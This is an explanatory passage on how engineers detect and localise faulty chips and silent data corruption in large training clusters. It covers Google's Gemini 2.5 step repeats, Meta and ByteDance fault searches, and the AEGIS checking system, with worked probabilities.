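Kochte and colleagues avoid repeating the computation by having the chip record its inputs and check bits whenever it detects an error. An engineer later simulates the circuit to see whether a fault in one place could explain several of the recorded errors. If so, the fault is probably intermittent, because separate particle strikes rarely hit the same place.

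In simulations with several transient faults, the method mistook them for an intermittent fault 12.7% of the time. It mistook intermittent shorts between two wires for transient faults in about 5% of cases. When only one error is recorded, the method can't classify it.

### Repeated steps in Gemini 2.5

Google published the clearest figures on repetition during training in its Gemini 2.5 report. The training software immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each chip to find the source. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of these repeats confirmed hardware corruption:

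0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015

That is about one step in 6,700. The other 94% of alarms were not confirmed, and most were probably ordinary jumps in the loss or the gradients, which also occur on sound hardware. This many false alarms is acceptable because each requires only one extra step. With this method, Google needed a few minutes to find a faulty machine, while on earlier large runs it sometimes needed many hours.

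The rate leaves out any corruption that didn't make the metrics look suspicious. This could be a large share of all corruption, since all the faulty servers in the experiments by Ma and colleagues produced normal-looking loss curves during pretraining. Some of the unconfirmed alarms may also have been real, because the checksums would match if the software repeated a step on the same chips and a chip made exactly the same error again. Google doesn't specify which chips ran the repeats.

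The rate also can't be converted into a failure rate per chip, because Google didn't publish the number of chips and one defective chip may have corrupted several steps before its removal. If each step took ten seconds, a confirmed corrupted step would have occurred about every 19 hours, far more often than the one event every week or two that Google had expected for the first Gemini model. But the newer run may have used more chips, and the older figure is for events, not steps.

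### Searching a cluster by halves

Once engineers know that a cluster contains a faulty machine, they can find it by repeating a computation. Meta runs short training jobs on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster until it has a small group that still produces NaN values. With 1,024 servers, halving the group each time takes ten rounds.

Meta acknowledges that the search depends on reproducing the fault, which isn't always possible. Suppose that the faulty server produces a NaN in 90% of the short jobs. If the engineers test one half and move on to the other when the first is clean, they make a wrong turn in 5% of rounds, because the faulty server is in the tested half only half of the time. Their chance of finding it is

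0.95^10 = 60%

Running each job three times would raise this to 99.5%, provided that the runs are independent.

ByteDance's system, described by Wan and colleagues, needs fewer rounds. It divides the machines into groups in two ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and replays the job in every group. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross. With 1,024 servers in a 32 × 32 grid, the fault has to appear only twice, which gives a success rate of 81% in the same example. If no row fails, the engineers also know immediately that they have to repeat the round.

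In both methods the test jobs are smaller than the original, which can change the load and the calculations. Zheng and colleagues found that losses differed more between fault-free jobs on 64 and 128 GPUs than between jobs with and without a defective GPU. A slightly wrong loss is therefore harder to recognise than a NaN, which is obvious in a job of any size.

### AEGIS

AEGIS, a system by Lei and colleagues, tests each GPU during training by repeating some of its real work. Training programs often discard activations after the forward pass to save memory, then compute them again for the backward pass. AEGIS condenses the original and recomputed activations into short fingerprints and compares them. It also calculates checksums for a sample of other operations. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation, usually while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs.

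During 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found the 18 incidents mentioned earlier, on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

The first half of the period had 13 incidents and the second half had 5. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time.

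All the incidents recurred on the same GPUs, seconds to days later. Lei and colleagues call the faults permanent, but since the GPUs worked correctly in between, they were intermittent in the sense used here. The absence of transient faults isn't surprising, because at the rough rate of 100 FIT estimated earlier for Google's TPU, particles would have caused three or four silent errors in that time, and AEGIS checked only some of the calculations.

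AEGIS also issued 21 weaker warnings when a GPU's checksums differed greatly from those of other GPUs doing the same kind of work. Eleven involved GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six involved a single GPU over a month, and offline tests never reproduced the problem. This GPU may well be defective, but the only evidence is its behaviour during training.

### The same device or a different one

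Repeating a calculation on the same device can repeat the error. If a slow circuit caused it, the circuit will still be slow a second later, and the chip will probably still be hot and working on the same numbers. Facebook's core 59 returned 0 for 1.1^53 in all three repetitions. Comparing those answers with each other would not have revealed the error, but comparing them with a sound second device's answer of 156 would have.

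| Fault on the first device | Repeat on the same device | Repeat on a sound second device |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Answers differ | Answers differ |
| Intermittent, same error again | Answers agree | Answers differ |
| Intermittent, no error this time | Answers differ | Answers differ |
| Permanent, same error again | Answers agree | Answers differ |

AEGIS's fingerprints compare two calculations on one GPU, and it apparently repeats suspicious calculations on the same GPU, since it adds no communication between GPUs. A GPU that always makes the same error would therefore pass both checks. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they observed was non-deterministic, but their method is much better at finding non-deterministic faults than fully repeatable ones.

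A GPU has many copies of each circuit, so a repeat on the same GPU may still use a different one. For this reason, Altenbernd and colleagues expect a real repeat to usually give a different result. In their simulation, they switched the fault off while repeating a step. However, engineers who want to compare results bit by bit often fix which circuit handles which part of the calculation. This removes harmless differences but makes the repeat more likely to use the same faulty circuit.

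Repeating a computation on a second device is a reliable check only if fault-free devices produce identical results. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculations and communication throughout training, which Zheng and colleagues found changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. After a suspicious event, ByteDance's system divides the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares the results. If the halves disagree and it isn't clear which is wrong, a third group of machines repeats the work. Meta describes a similar arrangement in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps.

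Repeating the computation on a different device is the stronger check for whether an answer is wrong, but it can't identify the kind of fault, because the two devices' answers differ in every row of the table. To identify the fault, engineers have to rerun the computation on the first device and compare the results with the answer they now know is right. Suppose that four in five disagreements between devices come from marginal chips, and that a suspect chip then passes 300 repeats under realistic conditions. If marginal chips err in 1% of repeats, the chance that the suspect chip is marginal falls from 80% to 16%. If they err in 0.1%, it falls only to 75%.
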